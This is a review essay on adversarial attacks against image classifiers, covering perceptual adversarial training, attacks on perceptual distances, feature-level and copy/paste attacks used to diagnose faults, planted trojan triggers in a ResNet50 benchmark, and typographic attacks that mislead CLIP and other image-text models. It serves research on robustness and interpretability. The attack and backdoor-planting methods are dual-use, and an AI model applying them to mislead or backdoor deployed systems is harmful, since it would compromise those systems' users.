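The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes in the 2020 experiments. For the PAT model, LPIPS was computed from the model's own activations. The last column shows the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
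|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

PAT's training included none of the five attacks, and the three structured attacks were also new to the norm-trained models. On those three, PAT averages 49.8%, compared with 36.9% for L2 training and 17.6% for L-infinity training. Most of its lead over L2 training comes from warping, and it does slightly worse than L2 training on JPEG. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 16.5 points below the ordinary model's, only slightly worse than the 13.8-point drop from L2 training.

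On CIFAR-10, the accuracy PAT loses on unaltered pictures depends heavily on which network measures the distance. With AlexNet, PAT withstood all four test attacks on 27.8% of pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. When the model being trained measured the distance with its own activations, the figures were 21.9% and 82.4%. Training directly against the worst of the four attacks on each picture gave 21.4% and 84.0%, but took about four times as long. PAT with AlexNet also resisted warping better than a model trained specifically against it, 64.5% to 53.9%.

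The paper also claims that PAT nearly doubles the average accuracy on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, from 26% to 49%. The individual results don't support so large a gain. The averages for the norm-trained models match the individual results only if accuracy on the attack each model trained on is counted as zero. Leaving that attack out, as an average over unseen attacks should, raises the L2-trained model's average from 25% to 34%. PAT's lead is then about 15 points, which is still substantial.

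Other researchers, Kaufmann and colleagues, found a much smaller lead when they ran their eight core attacks on models trained on 100 ImageNet classes. PAT had a UA2 of 26.2 and L2 training had 25.0. (Their text gives 22.6 for the best norm-trained model, but the full results give 25.0.) Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's UA2 to 29.5 but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 75.0% to 69.4%. The polygons and wood rings that some of these attacks add are plainly visible, so they probably lie outside PAT's budget, which is meant for changes people can't see. PAT seems to generalise well to other faint changes and much less well to conspicuous ones.

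Methods that use no perceptual distance did at least as well in the same benchmark. On CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which varies the training images, raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. A method that learns noise for several norms at once reached a UA2 of 51.1, compared with 39.8 for L-infinity training alone.

PAT models also remain highly vulnerable to the perceptual attacks they are trained to resist. The full LPA attack cut the accuracy of the PAT model in the table to 2.4%, and that of the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%. Training with a perceptual budget gives broader protection than training with a pixel budget, but models are much further from withstanding every change within a perceptual budget than within a pixel budget.

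### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS computes distances with a neural network, so an attacker can use gradients to mislead it just as they would a classifier. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) states that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to such attacks, citing *E-LPIPS* (2019) and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), among others.

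LPIPS can therefore fail in the same two ways as an Lp norm. PAT never trains on a picture that looks unchanged but has a large LPIPS distance from the original, so an attacker can still use it. A picture that looks clearly different but has a small distance keeps the original's label, which may be wrong for the new picture.

Two of the proposed repairs adapt defences used for classifiers. *E-LPIPS* compares the pictures under an ensemble of random transformations, so a change has to distort the distance under many of them at once. *R-LPIPS* (2023) builds the distance on adversarially trained features. But adversarial training also needs a limit on the perturbations. If that limit is an Lp ball, the distance meant to replace the norm depends on the norm again, and may be no more reliable against warps than the norm-trained classifiers in the 2019 tests.

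### A budget that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid neural networks altogether. Their measure, Projected Displacement (PD), asks how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. For a picture x, they take 50 representative training pictures from every other class, which for ImageNet makes 49,950. Each one defines an unsafe direction u, the straight line in pixel space from x to that picture. The threat of a change δ is

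PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all u, of max(0, δ · u) / (½ × distance to that picture)

where δ · u is the length of the part of δ that points along u.

Suppose x shows a dog, and the only other picture is a cat at an L2 distance of 10. A change of length 4 straight towards the cat has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8, and one of length 8 has a threat of 1.6. A change of length 8 at right angles to that line, or directly away from the cat, has a threat of zero. Moving in a straight line from the dog to the cat cross-fades the two pictures, so the threat reaches 1 when the image is half dog and half cat.

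PD can rate even strong noise as harmless, because random noise is nearly at right angles to every unsafe direction. In one example, four changes to a photograph of rose hips each had an L-infinity norm of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in saturation left the rose hips recognizable, while the fourth change replaced them with something else. PD separated the fourth change from the others, which no L-infinity threshold could do.

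The researchers then compared the measures on 150 combinations of corruption and severity, such as blur, fog and compression, and on swaps between photographs of different classes. A single PD threshold excluded the swaps while allowing most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a newer learned distance tuned on human judgements, did the same, but PD requires neither human judgements nor a pretrained network. PD is also easy to use in an attack because halving a change halves its threat, so an attacker can bring a change back within the budget by shrinking it.

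The swaps are an easy test, however. Replacing one photograph with another removes all of the original, and so does moving along any unsafe direction, so the two must align somewhat. An attacker could alter a small part of the picture that determines its class. One of the paper's examples suggests that PD would handle this badly. PD gave a corruption of only the background a threat of 1.4, above the recommended limit of 1, and a corruption of only the foreground a threat of 0.68. A version that counts only pixels on the main object corrected this, giving threats of 0 and 1.78, but it depends on software that finds the object.

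The 49,950 unsafe directions also cover only part of the input space. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 150,528 values, so at least 100,000 independent directions are at right angles to all the unsafe ones. Changes along these directions have zero threat, whatever their size, but they are not guaranteed to preserve the picture's class.

Muthukumar and colleagues also re-scored six models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all published by 2023. They ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, then adjusted the perturbed images to satisfy a PD limit as well. With the added limit, the best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12, the weakest under the L-infinity limit alone, rose from 4% to 17% and overtook one of the other models.

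The researchers take the higher accuracies as a sign that PD removes changes that alter a picture's true class. But adding any second limit cannot lower a model's accuracy, and the attack had not searched for changes that satisfy both limits. The researchers acknowledge that an attack adapted to the new limit would often give lower accuracies. The re-scoring also did not have people label the pictures that PD excluded, which would be necessary to support their interpretation.

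## Can people use structured attacks to name and predict a model's faults?

To explain a model's failure under attack in the predictive sense, a person has to name its cause and then forecast an error that nobody has yet seen. Most of the evidence that people can do this comes from feature-level attacks, which alter a picture through an image generator's internal variables. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) proposed a three-stage procedure. The researcher generates an attack with visible content, guesses which real object it resembles, and then tests the guess with a copy/paste attack, which pastes a photograph of that object into another picture to see whether the model makes the predicted mistake.

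### Making a readable patch

The generator they used, BigGAN, builds a picture in stages, starting from a coarse grid of numbers and refining it. The attack changes the numbers at one intermediate stage (and, slightly, the generator's inputs). The later stages then turn those numbers into part of a picture, so the change tends to appear as a shape or texture and not as scattered noise. It takes three main forms:

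- A patch attack generates a small square picture and places it over one sixteenth of a photograph.
- A region attack starts from a generated picture, replaces the numbers in one square area of an intermediate stage, and lets the generator finish the picture around them.
- A generalised patch attack finds the tenth of the pixels that a region attack changed most, cuts them out, and uses them as an irregular sticker on any photograph.

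In each case, the attacker searches for the change that minimises

average of −log p(target) + penalties

where p(target) is the attacked model's probability for the chosen wrong label. The average covers many photographs and distortions, and for the two kinds of patch also many positions. A patch that works on only one photograph therefore scores badly. This matters for diagnosis, because a feature that fools the model in one picture and nowhere else gives no basis for a forecast.

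In the full version, the penalties are

λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × fakeness + λ₃ × uncertainty − λ₄ × (−log c(target))

Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise. Fakeness is high when BigGAN's discriminator, the network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as generated. Uncertainty is low when a second classifier is confident in a single label for the patch. In the last term, c(target) is the second classifier's probability for the target label. If that label is "fly", a patch given a 50% chance of being a fly has a −log c of 0.69, and one given 1% has a −log c of 4.6. Because −log c is subtracted, the search favours the patch with the 1% chance.

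The last three terms make the patch look like something other than the target. Without them, an attack aimed at "fly" could draw a fly, which would teach us nothing about the model.

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50, collecting 250 disguised patches for each. The version that optimised pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise terms, fooled the network least effectively. As a control, they pasted in small, real photographs of the target class, and the network gave the target label an average probability of only 0.0024. The generated patches must therefore do more than add a small example of the target to the image.

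The patches also worked in the physical world. The researchers printed the best ten of 100 on paper and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The target label's average probability was 31%, more than half its average when the same patches were applied digitally.

### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

In one attack, the researchers tried to make the network label bees as flies. A patch made by optimising pixels contained no coherent object, but the generator's patch showed coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the network treats a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. To test this, they pasted a traffic light, a common object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" 97% after it.

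This meets the predictive standard, at least for one picture, because the traffic light image was a natural photograph that the attack had not produced, and the guess could have been wrong.

The association also seems to depend on the bee. When Casper and colleagues attacked pictures of traffic lights with the same target, the patches looked different. They also made pictures to maximise the network's score for "fly", with no bee involved, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Similarly, their attacks suggested that a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, although pictures optimised for "African elephant" alone were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". An attack that starts from bees can find features that matter only in combination with a bee, which a picture optimised for "fly" alone would leave out.

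The main weakness is that the researchers selected what to test and show. They chose the pairs of classes, looked through the patches for anything that resembled a natural object, and in most cases allowed themselves ten natural pictures per attack. They displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target's probability rose most. They don't say how many pairs of classes they tried and abandoned. They also left out the disguise terms in this experiment, so they had to judge for themselves whether a feature merely looked like the target.

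The paper also reports no comparison with unrelated objects. A traffic light may hide the parts of the insect that distinguish a bee from a fly, and the network was already unsure about this bee. Pasting a grey rectangle of the same size into all 50 photographs would show how much of the effect comes from covering the bee. The paper describes its evaluation as a proof of concept, which seems right.

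### Noodles in a frying pan

The first well-known copy/paste attacks came from a different method. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues, maps what the image classifier InceptionV1 has learned. The researchers ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network, recorded its activations and averaged similar ones into the cells of a grid. For each cell, they generated an image of what the average activation represents and added the label that activation most supports.

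One atlas showed how the network tells frying pans from woks. Most of the differences were expected, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but the network also treated noodles as evidence for "wok". OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a frying-pan picture fools the network 45% of the time. Other attacks that people designed this way succeed up to 93% of the time. In another case, a baseball changed the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

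The noodle example is more useful than its 45% suggests, because the reason is easy to see. Photographs of woks often contain noodles, so the network learned a correlation that has nothing to do with the shape of the pan. A developer could respond by adding photographs of noodles in frying pans to the training data. (OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rate for the same pans without noodles, which wouldn't be zero, because the two objects look alike.)

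The idea of using noodles, though, came from an atlas of the network's responses to ordinary pictures, not from an adversarial attack. The copy/paste attack only tested the idea. Copy/paste attacks can test an explanation from any source, so a successful one isn't by itself evidence that feature-level attacks are useful. The advantage of feature-level attacks is that they can build features that no available picture contains, whereas an atlas depends on the pictures used to make it.

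### Searching for the object automatically

In the 2021 procedure, a person had to look at every patch and think of a matching object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced that step with a search called SNAFUE:

1. Generate 30 feature-level patches for a pair of classes and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run them through the attacked network, along with 265,457 natural pictures, and record the activations in its next-to-last layer.
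3. Select the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the generated patches, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target label in its top ten.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The researchers attacked ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet network, with natural pictures that covered about 15% of each photograph. Their search found working pictures for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that earlier researchers had reported as successful, and the objects usually resembled those people had chosen.

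They then widened the search to the five labels that the network most often confused with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural pictures. Of these pictures, 3,451 (6.9%) caused the intended error at least half the time. When the researchers ran the same screening on pieces cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% reached that level. SNAFUE's pictures, chosen to look unlike the target to the network, were therefore about two thirds as likely to succeed as pieces of the target photographs.

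A control with random natural pictures would have been more informative. The paper reports that for all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural picture fooled the network on at least one photograph. But each pair had 500 chances, from ten selected pictures and 50 photographs, and the network already tended to confuse the two classes. The researchers also appear to have measured success on the same 50 photographs they used to pick the ten pictures, which would make the success rates higher than on new photographs.

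Some of the results are easy to describe. Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, presumably because cats like to sit in boxes, and young children made it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. It also associated red or orange cars with fiddler crabs, and parallel lines with spatulas, for no obvious reason.

In the bee example, a person formed a rule and then tried it on a new object. SNAFUE instead starts by finding pictures that fool the model when pasted into an image, and a person then describes what those pictures have in common. The rule that the model classifies an envelope with a cat on it as a carton is a prediction about all cats, but the experiment's ten cats were selected because they had succeeded. Testing the rule would require pasting in cats that the search had not selected, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

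Casper and colleagues could not always find a rule in the selected pictures. For one pair of dog breeds, the pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. For damselflies and dragonflies, the pictures had no visible common theme. Casper and colleagues report hundreds of easily described faults, but don't say what share of the 5,000 searches produced one.

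Pairs of unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, since a car's vision system has to recognise pedestrians. The generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. Since the natural pictures were the closest matches that SNAFUE could find, the generated patches must owe much of their effect to something that the natural pictures lack. A person who correctly describes such a patch as "a red truck" could therefore still be wrong about why it works.

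### Planting faults to check the answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a natural fault in advance, so Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted their own faults for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A planted fault, or trojan, makes a network give a certain wrong label whenever a trigger is present. The researchers created twelve trojans of three types by further training a ResNet50 on ImageNet pictures, a few of which they had altered or relabelled.

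| Type | How they planted it | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 training images | A smiley emoji makes anything a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in a new texture | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained an object | A fork makes anything a "cicada" | 31–43% |

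Planting the faults lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 percentage points, so they would be hard to notice in a normal test.

They compared nine ways of making pictures that might reveal a trigger:

- TABOR, a security tool, searches for a small pattern of pixels that produces the target label, with penalties on the pattern's size and norm.
- Four versions of feature visualisation make pictures that strongly activate either the target label's output or neurons inside the network. Two of them build the picture from waves, and two use a small network (a CPPN) that produces smoother shapes.
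- The adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a patch directly.
- Two feature-level attacks use BigGAN. One changes its internal variables, as in 2021, and the other retrains the generator to produce many patches.
- SNAFUE searches for natural pictures.

For each fault, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten with the lowest loss. This selection was much fairer than in the earlier work, because they used the attack's own score instead of picking out the readable pictures. They then showed the ten pictures to participants, who chose which of eight features the pictures most resembled. One thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

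Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. According to the organisers of a later competition, people using the best method identified the trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, people recognised it about 42% of the time. SNAFUE, both feature-level attacks and one of the smoother visualisations did best on average, while TABOR and the wave-based visualisations did worst. Showing people the results from all the methods at once gave the highest average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

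No method worked for styles. If people did no better than chance on the four style faults, the best method must have averaged about 67% on the other eight. That is high enough to be useful for objects and patches, but an average can hide complete failures on individual faults, and every method did poorly on some.

Saliency maps did poorly on an easier version of the task, in which the pictures already contained the planted patch. Of the 16 saliency tools tested, only six located the patch better on average than a simple edge detector, and only one of those six did so consistently.

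The multiple-choice format may make weak methods look better than they are. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, yet Casper and colleagues suspect that people sometimes chose the correct answer because the noise happened to resemble it more than the alternatives. Participants also only had to say what they saw, not predict an error, although anyone who correctly identified the fork as the trigger could have predicted how the model would respond to a photograph of one.

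### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that reused the same network at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. In the first of its two challenges, entrants had to beat the 49% by producing ten pictures or captions for each known fault. RFLA-Gen2, a modified feature-level attack by Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record, but style faults remained unsolved.

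In the second challenge, entrants had to find four secret triggers, all natural objects, using any method. The table shows their guesses. The headings give the true trigger, the wrong label it produces, and how often it does so.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower (24%) | Carrot → drum (32%) | Chair → coho salmon (18%) | Potted plant → punching bag (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
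| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Answering an open question is harder than choosing from eight options, so two perfect scores are impressive. One came from a feature-level attack, and that score is the strongest evidence so far that such attacks can reveal the cause of a fault.

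The other came from TextCAVs, which generates no pictures at all. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, using a model trained on pictures and captions, and calculates

sensitivity = concept direction · gradient of the class score

A high value means that making the activations more carrot-like raises the score for "drum". Each word takes little computation to test, so the user can try as many as they like. For faults that have a name, a list of words therefore did as well as the best attack.

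Both perfect entries also compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which a developer would usually lack. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 also compared the altered network's answers with those of an unaltered one. When a fault arises in ordinary training, there is no fault-free copy of the network to compare with, and a second network trained on the same photographs might have learned the same fault.

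### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Casper and colleagues concede that finding planted faults may be much easier than real debugging, because planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and label. The patch triggers work more than 90% of the time, while few of SNAFUE's natural pictures worked even 50% of the time. But the strength of the link isn't the whole explanation, because entries also found weaker triggers. Four of the five found the chair trigger, which works only 18% of the time, and three found the potted plant, which works 40% of the time.

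Planted faults are also odder than natural ones. The researchers chose the target labels at random, which paired forks with cicadas, and anyone who sees a fork in a picture made for "cicada" will suspect it. Natural faults often involve related things, such as noodles and woks, so a person could easily mistake the noodles for a sensible clue.

For example, SNAFUE wrongly guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger for "punching bag". The competition rightly marked this incorrect, since nobody had planted that trigger. But the network could well have learned from ordinary photographs to associate boxing gloves with punching bags, and if so, SNAFUE found a real association that the benchmark doesn't reward. Prototype Generation had a similar difficulty. Strong natural features of a class tended to crowd out the planted ones, so a planted fault can be harder to find than a natural one.

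The largest difference may be that the tools received the target label and, where relevant, the source class. A developer looking for an unknown fault would have to inspect the pictures for each of 1,000 possible targets, or 999,000 pairs of source and target, and decide which associations are faults. The benchmark doesn't measure how many harmless associations a person would flag by mistake.

### The comparison with norm-bounded attacks

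None of these studies gave a norm-bounded attack the same test, so they don't show whether feature-level attacks are more informative than norm-bounded ones. The nearest equivalents are TABOR, which penalises the norm of its pattern, and the adversarial patch, which works on pixels but may change them by any amount within the patch. TABOR was among the worst methods, and the adversarial patch ranked between the best and worst groups.

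This suggests that pixel-level methods are harder to interpret, but it doesn't show how well a norm-bounded attack would do. To test that, researchers could run PGD on the network with planted faults, using one change that has to work across many photographs, and show participants ten enlarged results with the same eight options. Participants would probably do poorly, because a small change can produce "cicada" in many ways that don't involve drawing a fork. But the claim that structured attacks explain failures better is a comparison, and so far the evidence about norm-bounded attacks is mostly that researchers have looked at the noise and seen nothing meaningful in it.

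The feature visualisation that did well also complicates the claim, because it draws smooth shapes that raise the score for a label rather than attacking a photograph. Its drawing method, like that of the feature-level attacks, favours coherent shapes over noise, and this may matter more for readability than the attack itself.

### Words that mislead image-text models

The easiest fault to state is in CLIP, and exploiting it requires no generator. CLIP is an OpenAI model, trained on pictures with their captions, that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture. To classify a photograph, a user gives it a list of names and takes the best match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied what CLIP's neurons respond to and found that a word written in the picture can override the object shown. They called this a typographic attack.

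The examples are simple enough for anyone to repeat. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times scores 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with a handwritten note that has the same effect. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* reports that adding dollar signs can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

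The prediction came before the test, as the predictive sense requires. According to the contributors' notes in the paper by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read and proposed that text might mislead it. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked and found examples in real photographs. As with the noodles, the idea came from studying the model, and the attack was used to test it.

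People can also use the rule to predict which mistake the model will make. When Alcorn and colleagues turned a school bus on its side, they could predict that a network would be wrong, but they could hardly predict its answer. With a typographic attack, the wrong answer is usually the word on the note. Some of these errors depend on the list of names the model chooses from. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" partly fits both "apple" and "iPod", and the model would have a better option if the list included "an apple with a note on it".

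Newer models still have the fault. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading words beside them, covering hundreds of objects and words. The words significantly lowered the accuracy of the image-text models tested, including large ones that answer questions in sentences. Many of these large models process the picture with a separate network, and those whose image network was itself easy to mislead did worst. Pairing the image network with a larger language model reduced the errors and improved the model's understanding of the text, so a model can resist the attack without becoming worse at reading.

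They also found that text added by computer has much the same effect as handwriting. This supports the explanation because it suggests that the word causes the effect, rather than some peculiarity of the ink or paper.

People can even predict which words will work best. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, considered an attacker who must mislead a model on a set of pictures without repeating a word, because repetition would be easy to spot. They used CLIP's scores for how well each word fits each picture to choose the words, which raised the success rate on ImageNet pictures by 21% over random choices. The same scores helped them choose words for an attack on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. A rule that transfers between models is more useful than a patch that must be remade for each one, although these two models may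 share the fault because their training was similar.

These two measurements date from early 2025, so they don't show how strongly the newest models are affected. Researchers were still working on the problem in the summer of 2026. *QuISE* (2026) proposes a defence that edits content irrelevant to the user's question, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes one that needs no further training. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes a different failure, in which models read only one of two layers of writing in a picture, though people can read both. "The model believes what is written on the note" is a good first rule, but anyone relying on it also needs to know which writing the model will read.

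## Does readability come from the attack or from the model?

Feature-level attacks have produced changes that people can name, but mostly in experiments on standard models. An ordinary norm-bounded attack can also produce a readable change if the model is robust, so it is unclear how much of the readability comes from the attack's structure. Comparing both kinds of attack on standard and robust models helps separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the model.

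| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded attack | Looks like noise | Recognisable features of another class |
| Structured attack | Grouped attacks give compact regions with little visible meaning; generators give objects and textures | Meaningful edits in some examples, noise or meaningless patches in others |

### Plain attacks on robust models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, ran PGD on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad animal classes. The attack produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original when the model was standard, but it produced features of another class when the model was robust, and many of those pictures could pass for members of that class. PGD used no groups, warps or generator, so an attack doesn't need structure to produce a readable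 change.

However, these pictures needed very large L2 budgets. The budget on CIFAR-10 was 4.7, fifteen times the 0.314 used in training, and the budget on ImageNet was 40 times the training budget. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large can alter a picture's true class. If a picture of a dog has become a recognisable cat, labelling it a cat is correct. The pictures therefore show what a robust model treats as typical of a class, which may not explain its mistakes.

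Experiments with people give firmer evidence than a few example images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), online workers sorted pictures into nine categories. Low-norm changes made against robust models severely disrupted their answers, while those made against standard models barely affected them. In *L-WISE* (2024), researchers improved people's recognition accuracy by changing pixels to raise a robust model's logit for the correct class, and larger L2 budgets improved it more.

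### Why the same attack gives different pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse a simple mathematical case that shows how training can have this effect. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two features. A visible one, such as the shape of the face, averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1. A faint one averages only +0.2 and −0.2, but its variance is 0.01, so it is much more consistent. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance:

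- visible feature: 1 / 1 = 1
- faint feature: 0.2 / 0.01 = 20

An L2 attack changes the features in proportion to these weights, so the faint feature changes 20 times as much as the visible one, and a person sees very little difference.

Adversarial training acts roughly as if every feature had extra variance. If the extra variance is 1, the visible feature's weight becomes 1/2 = 0.5 and the faint feature's becomes 0.2/1.01 ≈ 0.2. The same attack now changes the visible feature two and a half times as much as the faint one, so the cat starts to look like a dog.

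Giving up weak features lowers accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues study a case with many weak features and one strong feature that predicts the correct label 95% of the time. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Helland and VanHoudnos compared seven ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (2020). They ran targeted PGD from random noise for 2,048 steps, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and judged the results by eye. Adversarial training with PGD or FGSM gave the most recognisable pictures, including a deer and a truck. A model trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients gave recognisable parts, such as tyres and antlers. The standard model's pictures looked mostly like noise, though someone who knew the target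 could make out a bird or a ship.

Helland and VanHoudnos attribute the readability to two effects of adversarial training. It smooths the model's scores, and it turns the boundary between classes so that the gradient points towards real examples of the target class. They tested whether smoothness alone is enough using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a separate penalty on how far an attack can shift the model's output, and found that it isn't. When they raised the weight of that penalty to 10,000, the model classified every image as a ship. No attack could change its output, and the attacked pictures showed nothing recognisable. With an ordinary weight, TRADES produced the most robust of the seven models but less recognisable pictures than PGD training did, so a robustness score doesn't reliably predict readability.

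Helland and VanHoudnos also avoid the word "interpretable", because it isn't clear to them that a recognisable picture explains how a model decides. But one of their observations comes closer to an explanation. Pictures aimed at "horse" often included a rider, and about 20% of the horses in CIFAR-10's training set have one. Although the attack had no structure at all, this suggests a testable fault, as with the noodles and the wok. A person sitting on something else might push the model towards "horse". Helland and VanHoudnos mention the riders only as an anecdote and report no such test.

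### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

With a standard model, a readable attack may miss the usual cause of the errors. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker may make. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation. They tested whether networks learn such features from ordinary photographs:

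1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Make a small change that leads a standard model to answer "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Store the changed picture under the label "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the new networks were right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

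| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest accuracy but is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test a cat and get them all wrong, so any correct answers must come from the faint changes. With random labels, by contrast, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack had slightly altered.

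The noise that fools a standard model therefore contains patterns that also help to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods that favour human-friendly explanations hide features the model uses. The same criticism seems to apply to attacks that can only produce objects and textures. Adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee may make the model label it a fly, while most of the model's ordinary confusions between bees and flies depend on something people cannot see.

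Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are truly useful, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attack that draws a dog's face may show something close to the cause of the model's error.

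Some adversarial examples don't use these features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built examples that can't teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of model weights. Patterns in the training photographs would not explain them.

### More features than dimensions

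Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can keep 20 features completely separate. If each feature is rare, the layer can store many more by giving them directions that partly overlap, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

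Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If an attacker activates each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to "cat", but together they add 1. On this account, the change looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features interfered about twice as much in the standard network as in the robust one.

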